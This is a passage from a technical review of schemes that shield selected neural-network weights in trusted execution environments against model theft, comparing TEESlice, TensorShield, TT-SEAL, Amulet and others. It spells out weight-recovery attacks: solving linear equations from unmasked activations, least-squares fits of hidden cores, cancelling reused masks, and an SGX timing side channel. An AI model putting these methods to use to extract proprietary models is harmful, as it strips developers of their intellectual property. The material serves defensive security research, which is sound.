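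Reviewers of the conference paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of masks. Zhang and colleagues replied that the TEE could request a new batch when fewer than, say, 5% were left. This would work for a device with a good connection, but working offline is one of the main reasons to put a model on a device.

A developer also cannot apply TEESlice to a finished model. Magnitude and NNSplitter start from existing weights, whereas TEESlice needs the private training data and a new training run. Zhang and colleagues kept the total training time equal to that of an ordinary private model, so TEESlice may add little work for a new product. For a model already in use, the developer has to train a replacement, and any stolen copies of the old model still work as well as before.

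The method also depends on a public model that suits the task. This is reasonable for photo classifiers, and Li and colleagues extend the method to large language models by training small additions to a public one. A company whose main asset is a model it trained from scratch has no public backbone to expose, and there are no public substitutes for the model's large weights. The attack on Magnitude would probably be weaker against such a model, but the benchmark does not test this because every victim model in it began as a public one.

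## Do importance scores find the weights an attacker needs?

A weight is important if the network performs badly without it. An attacker needs to get that weight from the victim model only if they can't get a good enough value elsewhere, such as from a public model or by training on a few hundred labelled pictures. The scores that developers borrowed from pruning measure importance but ignore how easily an attacker can replace a weight.

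For example, suppose the developer fine-tuned the neuron with the weights 0.91, 0.40 and −0.06 from a public neuron with the weights 0.90, 0.10 and −0.05. The last column gives, for each weight, the error in the neuron's sum before ReLU if the thief uses the public value for that weight and the correct values for the other two.

| Victim's weight | Public weight | Typical input | Contribution to the output | Error with the public weight |
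|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| −0.06 | −0.05 | 20 | −1.20 | 0.20 |

Magnitude ranks the first weight highest, while the gradient and the contribution both favour the third. But the thief most needs the second weight, which makes the smallest contribution of the three. (On this particular input, ReLU would hide part of the 0.30, because the sum falls below zero. On inputs with a larger sum, the whole error would come through.)

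A small change to the first-order estimate, $|w\,\partial L/\partial w|$, gives the right order. The damage from replacing a weight with its public value is roughly

$$\left|\,(w - w_{\text{public}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|.$$

This takes no more computation than the original estimate. However, it ignores the thief's later training, which may easily recover a weight that has no good public substitute. It also treats each weight separately, although errors can cancel. If the developer shields both the second and third weights, the thief's errors of −0.30 and +0.20 add up to −0.10, so on this input shielding both does less damage than shielding either one alone.

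### Important layers that are easy to replace

In whole networks, too, a layer can be important and still be replaceable. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, overwrote one layer of a trained network at a time with either new random numbers or the values the layer had before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, new random numbers in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but restoring the starting values seriously reduced accuracy only in the first layer.

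The larger ResNets also tolerated having most of their blocks reset one at a time. A ResNet-152's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%. The increase was larger for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from 34.74% to 38.54%.

These networks started from random values that a thief would not know. A developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from its public weights instead. If the pattern also holds for fine-tuned models, a thief could take many important layers from the public model. How far a layer had moved from its starting values did not clearly predict whether Zhang, Bengio and Singer could safely reset it, so comparing weights is not enough to find the layers a thief needs.

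Bringer, Chabanne and Guiga (2020), in *Premium Access to Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to take the attacker's training into account. They argued that an attacker could use a short training run to recover weights that settle early, so a developer should protect weights that are still changing near the end. When they randomised 62 of the 14 million parameters in a face-recognition network, the share of genuine users it rejected at a fixed false-acceptance rate rose from 0.70% to 0.86%. The network had performed about that well after 8 of its 13 passes through the training data.

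Such a copy would probably be good enough for most thieves. A weight may also keep changing because its value hardly affects the loss, in which case a thief does not need it.

### How TensorShield scores a tensor

TensorShield scores each tensor for both importance and replaceability. Sun and colleagues began with the score from ElasticTrainer, a system that speeds up training on small devices by updating only selected tensors. It adds up each weight's gradient times its latest training update. They found that this overrated tensors with many weights, which an attacker could often retrain easily, and tensors that an attacker could get from the public model. Their own score for tensor $k$ is

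$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right)\Big(1 - \cos\big(A_k^{\text{victim}},\, A_k^{\text{public}}\big)\Big).$$

The first factor estimates how much the latest update $\Delta w_i$ reduced the loss, averaged over the tensor's $n_k$ weights, with the update's sign chosen so that a reduction counts as positive. The second factor, which Sun and colleagues call "attention transition", compares the public and victim models' Grad-CAM heat maps, $A_k$, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced each network's answer. If the maps match, their cosine similarity is 1 and the score is zero.

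Suppose one tensor has an importance of 0.8 and a heat-map similarity of 0.95, and another has an importance of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.4. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.12, so the developer would shield the second tensor first, although it is only a quarter as important to training.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the first convolutional tensor's map highlighted similar parts of the picture in both this model and its public counterpart, so the tensor's score fell. A tensor in the third of four stages had a very different map from the one in the public model and kept a high score.

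Heat maps measure replaceability indirectly. A tensor's map also depends on the rest of the network, so it can change even if fine-tuning never changed the tensor's weights. The developer could check the heat maps by putting each public tensor into the victim model, one at a time, and measuring the loss of accuracy. A ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional tensors, so this would take only 20 test runs. The check would still not account for the attacker's training.

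### How it decides how much to shield

The score gives only the order. To decide how many tensors to shield, the developer simulates a theft:

1. The developer shields the $k$ highest-scoring tensors and fills the gaps with public ones.
2. The developer asks the victim model to label a few pictures, fewer than 1% of the number in the training set, and trains the copy on them.
3. If the copy does too well, the developer shields more tensors and tries again. The target is an accuracy no more than one percentage point above the black-box baseline.
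4. Once the copy meets the target, the developer reduces the share of weights shielded within each chosen tensor for as long as the copy still meets it.

Training every copy to the end would take about 100 passes through the pictures. Sun and colleagues found that they could judge a shield after 10.9 passes on average, by comparing the starting loss and how quickly it fell with the same figures when everything was shielded.

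### What TensorShield achieved

Sun and colleagues tested four networks on four image datasets. On average, model stealing reached 1.03 times the black-box baseline and membership inference 1.00 times. To reach the same stealing target, TensorShield shielded 87.82% fewer weights than a score based on integrated gradients (a difference of 50.60 percentage points) and 70.32% fewer than ElasticTrainer's score (17.62 points). These averages imply that TensorShield shielded about 7% of the weights, the gradient score about 58% and ElasticTrainer's score about 25%.

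For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield shielded about 8% of the weights. Shielding the last four layers covered more than 85% of the weights and still did not stop the theft. TensorShield left five tensors exposed that ElasticTrainer's score had picked. It left three exposed because the public versions did just as well, and two because of their size.

This is the best evidence that a score designed around the attacker can beat one designed around the output. But part of the advantage comes from how the methods were compared. TensorShield divides a tensor's importance by its number of weights, which favours small tensors, and Sun and colleagues measured success by how few weights each method shielded. A simple rule that shields small tensors first might also have done well on that measure.

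The 8% is also hard to compare with the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which Magnitude needed 94.71% for the same network and dataset. The benchmark's figure is a share of the computation, and in a ResNet-18 the first half of the convolutional layers does about half the computation with only about 6% of the weights. TensorShield's victim ResNet-18 was also less accurate on CIFAR-100, at 60.72% compared with 81.63% in the benchmark.

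### A stronger attacker than the simulated one

The simulation tested only one attacker, with one set of pictures and one training method. That attacker gained almost nothing from the exposed weights, but an attacker with more pictures might gain more. The shielded 8% of a ResNet-18 is about 900,000 weights. A few hundred pictures may be too few to learn them, which would explain why the attacker did no better than a black-box attacker, who starts with only the public model. With 5,000 pictures, an attacker who has the other 92% might learn the missing weights well, while a black-box attacker would still have to adapt the whole network.

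In Ren and colleagues' PrivDNN experiments, the exposed weights raised the accuracy of an attacker with 1,000 labelled pictures by more than 33 percentage points. TensorShield hides different weights, so this figure does not apply to it, but a customer can easily collect more labels than TensorShield's simulated attacker had.

Another danger is that a badly run simulation can make almost any shield look sufficient. A developer who relied on the apparently failed ResNet-34 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark would have accepted a shield of 1%.

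The developer can reduce both risks by simulating several attackers with different amounts of data and using the largest shield that any of them requires. TEESlice passed a test with different amounts of data, as expected, because it exposes only public weights. TensorShield exposes weights that private training has changed, so the developer has to measure its protection again for every stronger attacker.

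### TT-SEAL and compressed networks

The right choice of weights also depends on how the developer stores the network. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested SEAL's selection rule, which encrypts the kernel rows with the largest norms, on an ordinary and a compressed version of a ResNet-18. Encrypting about 50% of the ordinary version's weights reduced the attacker's success to the black-box baseline, but for the compressed version even encrypting more than 90% was not enough.

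The compression method was tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large table of weights with a chain of smaller tables, called cores, whose product is close to the original. In the simplest case, a table of 512 by 512 weights becomes the product of a 512-by-16 table and a 16-by-512 table, which together hold one-sixteenth as many numbers. Min and colleagues attribute SEAL's failure to the loss of redundancy. The exposed half of an ordinary network largely repeats information or adds little, but after compression each remaining number carries more information.

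They score each core $G$ by its sensitivity:

$$I(G) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial G}\right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert\frac{\partial y}{\partial G}\right\rVert^2\right]}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the network's list of output probabilities, and $\mu$ is the average norm of the cores in the same layer. The average under the root runs over held-out pictures. The formula does not include a public model or any other measure of replaceability.

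The developer encrypts cores from the lowest score to the highest until a simulated attacker's accuracy is within three percentage points of the black-box baseline. The sum of the encrypted cores' scores becomes the threshold. The developer then looks for the smallest set of cores whose scores add up to at least that threshold. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which each item has a value and a weight and the aim is to reach a given value with the least total weight.

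Suppose cores A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and contain 400, 300 and 100 weights. If encrypting A and B is enough, the threshold is their total score, 3. C alone reaches that threshold with the fewest weights, so the developer encrypts C and exposes A and B, although the simulation only showed that encrypting A and B works. Replacing A and B with C is valid only if equal total scores give equal protection.

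In Min and colleagues' tests, the threshold let TT-SEAL protect models about as well as full encryption while encrypting only 4.89% of the weights in a compressed ResNet-18, 6.46% in a VGG-16 and 15.92% in a MobileNetV2. The researchers also used the attacker's copies to make adversarial examples, changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. With a copy made from the unencrypted ResNet-18 layers, 98.80% of the examples fooled the victim model, compared with 13.82% under TT-SEAL and 13.83% under full encryption. Across all the networks and attack settings in the main comparison, the rates for TT-SEAL and full encryption differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

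The VGG-16 result is less informative because the attack was already weak. Even with twice as large a change per pixel and no encryption of the middle layers, only 26.49% of the examples fooled the model, compared with 10.59% under full encryption.

### What the order of encryption shows

Encrypting the lowest-scoring cores first is an odd way to test an importance score, because if the attack fails while the highest-scoring cores are still exposed, hiding those cores was not necessary. For the ResNet-18, the threshold was 0.44 on a scale that appears to run to 1, so cores that together had more than half of the total score could stay exposed in the calibration.

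A simpler explanation for TT-SEAL's success is that hiding any core disrupts its whole layer, because the layer's weights are the product of all its cores. If so, hiding the smallest core in each layer might work without a score. Testing this would require encrypting high-scoring, low-scoring and random cores separately, with the same total number of weights encrypted each time.

Min and colleagues' attacker also fills the hidden cores with random numbers. A thief with a suitable public model could do better, because a layer's weights depend linearly on each core if the others are known. Suppose a layer's table is the product of a hidden column (3, 1) and an exposed row (1, 2), and the public model has slightly different weights:

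$$W_{\text{victim}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{public}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.1 & 5.9 \\ 0.9 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The thief can find the column that best fits the public table by ordinary least squares. The first entry is $(3.1 \times 1 + 5.9 \times 2)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 2.98$, and the second is 1.02. This recovers the hidden column almost exactly, without any queries. If a layer has several hidden cores, the thief could fit them in turn, though less reliably. TT-SEAL always encrypts the first and last layers completely, so the thief would still have to train those.

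### Random selection at equal size

The most direct way to test an importance score is to compare it with a random choice of the same number of weights. Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) did this for homomorphic encryption in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*. Their attacker had too little data to train the model and could only guess the hidden weights. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the copy's accuracy was when the attacker set the hidden weights to zero. "Largest" means the weights or groups of weights with the largest average magnitude. Every row also hides the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs.

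| Share of weights hidden | Digits (MNIST), random | Digits (MNIST), largest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, biases only | 89.1 | 88.8 | 47.9 | 28.0 |
| 10% | 88.3 | 75.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 85.6 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 30% | 83.8 | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 72.0 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 28.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hiding the largest weights clearly did more damage on the digits. The CIFAR-10 results are less convincing because Rizomiliotis and colleagues trained separate networks for the two methods. The copies already differed by about 20 points with only the biases hidden, more than they did with 10% or 20% of the weights hidden.

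Even the clear result applies only before retraining. A thief who can train the network might recover from either choice, and research on pruning suggests that training can remove much of a score's advantage. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) reports that, after fine-tuning, image classifiers that had lost 25%, 50% or 75% of their filters at random were not much worse than ones pruned by the leading scores. Its follow-up, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), found the same for image classifiers with a wider range of scores. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) found that a score that better limits the immediate damage from pruning does not necessarily give a better network after fine-tuning.

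In an extreme example from *Small LLMs* (2026), a language model that had lost half its weights had a perplexity of 36,761.5 on a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a figure this high means the model was practically broken. Retraining on 50 billion tokens made it about as good as the other models pruned by half. Few thieves could afford that much training, but the example shows that the initial damage can be a poor predictor of the final result.

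*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), however, found that choosing neurons by their activity preserved a language model's performance better than random pruning at every size tested. The comparison seems to be of models before fine-tuning, so it mainly confirms that scores can predict immediate damage.

Pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores, whereas a shield removes those with the highest. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) comes closer to the thief's problem, because it removed neurons that a language model used to represent particular concepts. In its test, which was to recognise names in text, the neurons that looked most relevant to the task were easier to replace than random ones. Removing the same number of neurons at random did more damage, and the model recovered more slowly. After random removal, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to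 1, fell to 0.219 and had reached only 0.330 after two passes through the data. With more training, the model slightly exceeded its original performance.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark covers an attacker who does train. To reduce model stealing to the black-box baseline, the TEE had to do on average 95.42% of the computation when it held random layers, 90.60% when it held the largest weights, and 82.13% when it held whole layers from the output backwards. Choosing weights by magnitude therefore did slightly better than choosing layers at random, but worse than starting from the output, which needs no importance score. The comparison is rough, because the magnitude method shields single weights and the other two shield whole layers.

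### Can a better score solve the problem?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem arises because private training changes weights throughout the network. If they are right, a better importance score may make theft harder, but only a method like TEESlice can prevent the exposed weights from helping the attacker.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer's layer resets weaken this argument. Training had changed nearly every layer, but many of those changes made almost no difference to the network's answers. Private information can therefore affect all the weights while most of what the thief wants depends on a few of them. If so, using a score to find and shield those few could protect the model's accuracy, though the changes to the exposed weights might still reveal something about the training data.

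The resets also show why the weights an attacker needs are hard to find. Zhang, Bengio and Singer could safely reset many layers of a ResNet-152 one at a time, but resetting them all together badly damaged the network. By grouping the layers differently, they could reset about half of them at once with much less harm. Additive scores, such as TT-SEAL's, cannot account for such combinations. TensorShield partly avoids the problem by testing the whole set of shielded tensors in a simulated attack, but it uses its ranking to choose which sets to test.

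Besides looking for the most useful weights to shield, a defender can make the exposed ones less useful. Huang and colleagues describe TSQP, a scheme for models that store their weights as 8-bit integers. It shields the scale factors that convert results between layers and uses what they call "parameter de-similarity", presumably to make the exposed weights less like ones an attacker could find elsewhere.

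*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines separation with selection. The developer keeps a public model fixed and trains small additions, called adapters, on private data. During training, the developer adds random noise and uses reinforcement learning to rank the adapters by their effect on model stealing. The TEE holds only the highest-ranked adapters. The thief's copy was about 39% accurate, the same as when the TEE held all the adapters. Unlike TEESlice, AegisGuard leaves some privately trained weights exposed, so its protection could weaken against an attacker with more data or a better training method.

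## What does shielding single weights cost, and does running the model leak them?

Shielding 1% of the weights can add far more than 1% to the running time. The TEE has to store the positions of the shielded weights, multiply them separately, and exchange data with the faster processor at every layer that contains any. That exchange can also reveal the weights, because someone who sees a layer's inputs and outputs can often work out what the TEE computed.

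### Costs that a count of weights leaves out

The positions of scattered weights can take more memory than the weights themselves. In a ResNet-18, numbering one position takes 24 bits, three times as much as a weight stored as an 8-bit integer. Storing the gaps between shielded weights is more compact, but if 1% of the weights are shielded at random positions, no encoding can average less than about 8 bits per position. Shielding whole tensors instead requires almost no position data.

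Scattered weights also slow down the computation. A modern processor multiplies several neighbouring numbers with one instruction, which is hard to do when the TEE has to look up each weight's position and fetch the matching input. One percent of the multiplications therefore tends to take more than 1% of the time. How much more depends on the processor and the code, and TensorShield's published timings do not list this extra time separately.

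Moving activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, often adds the most overhead. In a ResNet-18 for 32-by-32-pixel images, an early layer outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32 numbers, or about 262 KB. Magnitude would shield 369 of that layer's 36,864 weights, or about 1.5 KB. Because it also applies ReLU in the TEE, the layer's entire output has to enter the TEE and leave it again, which moves more than 500 KB across the boundary.

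In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how much such crossings slow down a model on a chip with an AI accelerator. They simulated ShadowNet on the image classifier MobileNetV1. ShadowNet runs the ReLU steps in the TEE and disguises the layers outside it. Their figures imply that the simulated system took about 4.4 times as long as an unprotected model. Without disguising or masking, it still took about 46% longer than the unprotected model. Both figures exclude the delay of the communication channel itself.

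A developer can reduce this traffic by choosing what to shield. Wang and colleagues built AegisGuard because shielding every adapter caused too much communication between the TEE and the rest of the device. AegisGuard shields only some adapters and prunes them to shrink their activations. It cut latency by a factor of two to three compared with earlier ways of dividing a model, and Wang and colleagues also report that it reduced TEE memory use fourfold.

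### How much time selection saves

Sun and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on the HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor, after expanding the board's secure memory to 64 MB. They compared TensorShield with Occlumency, which runs the whole model in the TEE, and GroupCover, which runs disguised linear layers on the graphics processor and the non-linear steps in the TEE.

| Picture size | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield | Masking time in TensorShield |
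|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s | None |
| 128 × 128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s | 0.228 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s | 0.364 s |

TensorShield was 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. On the smallest pictures, it shielded about 8% of the weights but took 41% as long as the whole model. It saved some of that time by not decrypting weights, which took Occlumency 0.080 seconds per picture. For the larger pictures, TensorShield disguised its shielded tensors and ran them on the graphics processor, so part of the speedup came from faster hardware.

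Masking the activations to hide them was slow. On the smallest images, GroupCover took 0.403 seconds for masking alone, longer than Occlumency took to run the entire model. On the largest images, masking took 42% of TensorShield's time.

TT-SEAL has a different overhead because it treats the whole chip as trusted and only has to decrypt weights arriving from memory. Min and colleagues tested it on a 100 MHz prototype processor and report that, for a compressed ResNet-18, decryption took 2.76% of the total time, compared with 58% under full encryption.

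The two percentages do not measure the same thing. The paper's other timings imply that full decryption took 58% as long as the rest of the inference, or about 37% of the total time. Decryption's share of the total therefore fell from about 37% to 2.76%, and the model ran about 1.5 times as fast. The total covers decrypting weights, expanding the compressed layers and running the network. SEAL also encrypted activations on their way to memory, which would add to the total.

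### How activations reveal hidden weights

Suppose an attacker can see a layer's input $x$ and its corrected output $y$. The attacker also has the exposed weights and can run them on the same input. Write $\Delta$ for the hidden correction, the difference between the true and the exposed weights. Then

$$y - W_{\text{exposed}}\,x = \Delta\,x.$$

The attacker knows every term on the left, so each observation gives a linear equation in the hidden correction. This holds whether the developer withheld the weights or altered them.

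For example, a layer with one output might have the exposed weights 0.5, 2.0 and −0.3, and the true weights 0.5, 0 and −0.3. For the input (1, 2, 1), the exposed weights give 4.2 and the working model gives 0.2, a difference of −4.0. If the attacker knows that only the second weight is false, its correction times the second input, 2, must equal −4.0, so the correction is −2. The attacker therefore recovers the true weight, 2.0 − 2 = 0, from one run without any training.

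The attacker needs $k$ linearly independent inputs (none is a combination of the others) to recover $k$ hidden corrections at known positions in one row of the table. The same inputs work for every row, since all outputs of a layer share its input.

If the attacker does not know the positions, $n$ independent inputs are always enough for a row of $n$ weights, because the attacker can treat every weight as unknown. If only $k$ weights are false, $2k$ sufficiently varied inputs are enough to determine the correction. Two corrections with at most $k$ non-zero entries each differ in at most $2k$ places, so if they gave the same results on all these inputs, they would have to be identical. Finding the correction by trying every set of positions could take very long, but methods from signal processing find it quickly with somewhat more inputs.

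Convolutional layers make the attack easier because one picture supplies an equation for every position where the layer applies its weights. In the last stage of a ResNet-18 for small pictures, a filter has up to 4,608 weights and produces 16 values per picture, so an attacker who treats every weight as unknown needs at least 288 pictures. If Magnitude hid 1% of the filter, only about 46 weights would be missing. Three pictures could then be enough if the attacker knew which weights were hidden, and about six could be enough in principle if the attacker didn't.

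ReLU hides part of the result if the TEE applies it before releasing the output. A positive value gives the attacker an exact equation, but a zero only shows that the true sum was zero or negative. If half the values are positive, the attacker needs roughly twice as many pictures.

### Does this apply to Magnitude, NNSplitter and TensorShield?

The attack works only if the corrected outputs leave the TEE unmasked. Zhang and colleagues mention masks for other schemes but not for Magnitude. If Magnitude's outputs return to the graphics processor unmasked, an attacker can recover the shielded 1% of weights almost exactly. The attacker in their benchmark did not try this, so the benchmark may overstate Magnitude's protection.

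NNSplitter has the same weakness if the fast processor receives its corrected channels unmasked. An attacker could compare them with the uncorrected channels and learn from a single picture which filters the developer had altered. The 275 false weights in the ResNet-18 average about 14 per layer, so a few more pictures would normally reveal the rest. Whether an implementation is vulnerable depends on which values it sends out of the TEE, and we can't determine that from the list of 829 secret bytes.

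TensorShield sends some activations out unmasked. Sun and colleagues mask an activation only if its distribution differs noticeably between pictures from the training set and other pictures. This is a sensible test for membership inference, but it does not measure what the activation reveals about hidden weights. TensorShield used no masks on the 32-by-32 pictures. If both the input and the output of a shielded tensor cross the boundary for these pictures, an attacker could set up the equations above. Sun and colleagues did not do this in their simulated theft.

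### One-time pads and what they cost

The TEE can prevent this by masking the activations before they leave it, as TEESlice does. It adds random numbers $r$ to a layer's input $x$, so the graphics processor receives only $x + r$ and returns $W(x + r)$. The TEE subtracts $W r$ to get $W x$, adds the output of the layer's shielded part and applies ReLU. It then masks the result with a new $r$ for the next layer, so each mask is a one-time pad, used only once.

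Adding a random decimal number as a pad does not hide $x$ perfectly, because an unusually large sum suggests that $x$ is large. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that designers therefore convert all values to integers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever $x$ is.

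Multiplying the weights in the example above by 10 gives 5, 20 and −3. Adding the mask (40, 77, 95) to the input (1, 2, 1) gives (41, 79, 96). From this masked input, the graphics processor computes 1,497, which leaves a remainder of 83 when divided by the prime 101. The mask alone gives 1,455, which leaves a remainder of 41. The TEE subtracts 41 from 83 to get 42, scales this back to 4.2, and adds its secret correction of −4.0 to get the true output of 0.2.

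As with TEESlice, computing $W r$ takes as much work as computing the layer itself. The TEE can compute $W r$ in advance, but it must then store the result. For the early ResNet-18 layer with 262 KB of output, each use would require another 262 KB of stored results, assuming the TEE regenerates the mask from a short seed. Sun and colleagues cite overheads of 150% and 160% for ShadowNet on two networks, which they attribute to refreshing masks.

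Shielding fewer weights does little to reduce this overhead. A scheme that hides one weight in every layer has to mask nearly as many activations as one that hides half the weights, unless it can confine the masks to a few channels.

Some designers save work by storing a small set of masks with their results and mixing these in new proportions each time. Saini and colleagues showed that this is unsafe. Suppose the TEE stores ten masks and the attacker runs the same picture eleven times. Subtracting the first run's masked activations from those of each other run cancels the activations and leaves only differences between masks. These differences normally reveal every direction in which a mask can point, and the activations are unmasked in all other directions. In a layer with 4,096 activations, the attacker can therefore read 4,086 independent combinations of them.

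Saini and colleagues used this kind of weakness to recover the secrets of one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. They assumed a perfect TEE and needed no public model.

### Reading weights through a working TEE

Masks do not help if the TEE's behaviour reveals the weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from a network that ran entirely inside Intel SGX. The network predicted insurance costs from 11 inputs, and its first layer had 100 neurons with 1,200 weights and constants in total.

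Spielman and colleagues exploited the exponential function that each of these neurons applied to its sum. If the sum was above about 88.72, the result would be too large to store, so the software took a shortcut. SGX hides the data from the operating system, but the operating system can still interrupt the program after every instruction and see which block of memory it is using. Spielman and colleagues could therefore count the instructions and tell whether the software had taken the shortcut for a neuron.

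They raised one input until the shortcut appeared, then repeatedly halved the interval to find the exact switching point. At that point, they knew that

$$i_1 w_1 + i_2 w_2 + \dots + i_{11} w_{11} + b \approx 88.72.$$

Twelve such equations, some of them from a similar threshold for very negative sums, give a neuron's 11 weights and its constant $b$. With 20 search steps per equation, the attack recovered the whole layer in 24,000 runs, plus some for calibration, without using the model's answers. The average error was 0.008 and the worst was 4.5. Five more steps per equation reduced these to 0.0005 and 0.26.

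Weights in deeper layers were harder to recover, since an attacker cannot freely choose the inputs to those layers. In a smaller network, Spielman and colleagues got only partial information about the second layer and could not determine the signs of its weights. ReLU did not leak in their main setup, where the compiler happened to produce code without branches, but it leaked when compiler optimisation was switched off.

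This attack would take less work against a partial shield, because an attacker who already has all but one of a neuron's weights needs only one equation instead of 12. Developers can prevent the leak by writing functions that run the same instructions for every input, as cryptographers do. Limiting the number of runs also helps, but is difficult on a device that the attacker owns. Intel no longer makes consumer processors with SGX, but other researchers have shown that programs can be observed step by step in a similar way on newer server TEEs from AMD and Intel. Spielman and colleagues did not demonstrate their attack on TrustZone.

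### Is it still worth selecting weights?

Shielding only selected weights made sense when the alternative was a slow processor with a few megabytes of secure memory. Three newer designs aim to protect every weight while still using the accelerator.

| System | Requirements | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorShield | TrustZone, with 64 MB of secure memory in the main tests | 23–46% of the time needed to run a ResNet-18 wholly in the TEE | Measured on a phone-class board |
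| ASGARD | A trusted hypervisor and control over the accelerator's memory access | From 1.36% less to 6.07% more time than an unprotected model | Measured on six models |
| Amulet | A TEE, any graphics processor and up to about three times the storage | 2.8–4.8 times the latency of an unprotected model | Measured on a laptop |
| Tessera | A new decryption circuit in the chip | 1.6% of memory bandwidth | Projected |

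ASGARD has the lowest measured overhead. It runs the model in a virtual machine, a separate software computer that a small program called a hypervisor isolates from Android. While the model runs, the virtual machine controls the accelerator directly, and the hypervisor blocks everything else from reaching its memory. ASGARD doesn't have to disguise layers and send them outside the TEE, so the activations stay hidden too.

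The main delay comes from operations that the accelerator cannot perform, because each one interrupts the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues reordered the work to group these operations. For one small language model, this cut the overhead from 33.88% to 3.26%. One protected model ran faster than its unprotected version, probably because only the protected one used the improved order.

ASGARD works on existing chips, but an app developer cannot install it alone, because the device's manufacturer has to extend the hypervisor and give it control of the accelerator. ASGARD also leaves the weights unencrypted in memory, so someone who taps the memory chips can read them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) also let the normal and secure worlds take turns using the accelerator, but within TrustZone.

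Amulet asks less of the manufacturer. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, disguise all the weights with secret random matrices and let the graphics processor run the disguised model from start to finish. In simplified form, a layer's weights $W$ become $Q_1^{-1} W Q_2$. If the input arrives as $xQ_1$, the result is

$$(xQ_1)(Q_1^{-1} W Q_2) = xW Q_2,$$

which is the correct output in the disguise that the next layer expects. The TEE masks the picture at the start and restores the answer at the end, so data enters and leaves it only at those two points.

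ReLU is harder because applying it to mixed values gives the wrong answer. Amulet temporarily replaces the mixing with a reordering and scaling that do not interfere with ReLU, which adds four matrix multiplications. Each inference also needs fresh masks, which take 0.006 seconds to prepare for a ResNet-18 and 0.72 seconds for the language model GPT-2 small. Mao and colleagues exclude this time from the latency because the TEE can prepare the masks beforehand.

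Mao and colleagues claim to prove that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original, but this claim is too strong as stated. Multiplying a table of zeros by any matrix still gives zeros, so a disguised activation can reveal whether the true one was all zeros. The reordered values are also exposed on the graphics processor when it applies ReLU. This does not show that a thief can recover the weights, but Amulet needs testing by attackers who look for such leaks.

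Naskar designed Tessera after copying whole models out of a Jetson's shared memory. Tessera keeps all weights encrypted in shared memory, and a circuit next to the accelerator decrypts them as they arrive. The circuit calculates the decryption bits from a key and the memory address while it waits for the data. On three platforms, software took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds to produce these bits, while fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6 nanoseconds, so decryption should add little delay.

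Nobody has built the circuit yet, and Naskar's design covers the weights but not the activations. If the accelerator writes activations to shared memory unencrypted, an attacker could solve for each full row of weights, even if all the weights are encrypted. Tessera would then need to encrypt activations as well, which would add overhead beyond the 1.6%.

For a manufacturer that can give the TEE access to the accelerator, protecting the whole model now adds so little overhead that choosing weights has no obvious benefit. An app developer has fewer options, and selection may still help on cheap devices that have no accelerator. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+ without an accelerator, TensorShield was on average 2.1 times as fast as Occlumency. The developer would still have to check which activations leave the TEE.

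## Does the approach work for large language models?

Most tests so far used image classifiers with millions of weights. Language models have billions, and in some of them, removing a single weight makes the model produce gibberish. Shielding that weight would take only a few bytes of secure memory, but it would probably do little to stop a thief, who can find nearly the same value in the public model.

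### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such a number a super weight. When they set one to zero in Llama-7B, the model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead kept the super weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, including some larger than it, accuracy was 69.22% and perplexity was 6.08.

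A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in the last matrix of a feed-forward part, usually in an early block. They found one to three in most models and six in Phi-3-mini, which had the most.

Super weights are easy to find because they cause spikes in the activations. Write $x_k$ for the inputs to the matrix and $y_j$ for its outputs, so that $y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$. If one input and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum:

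$$y_j \approx W_{jk}\,x_k.$$

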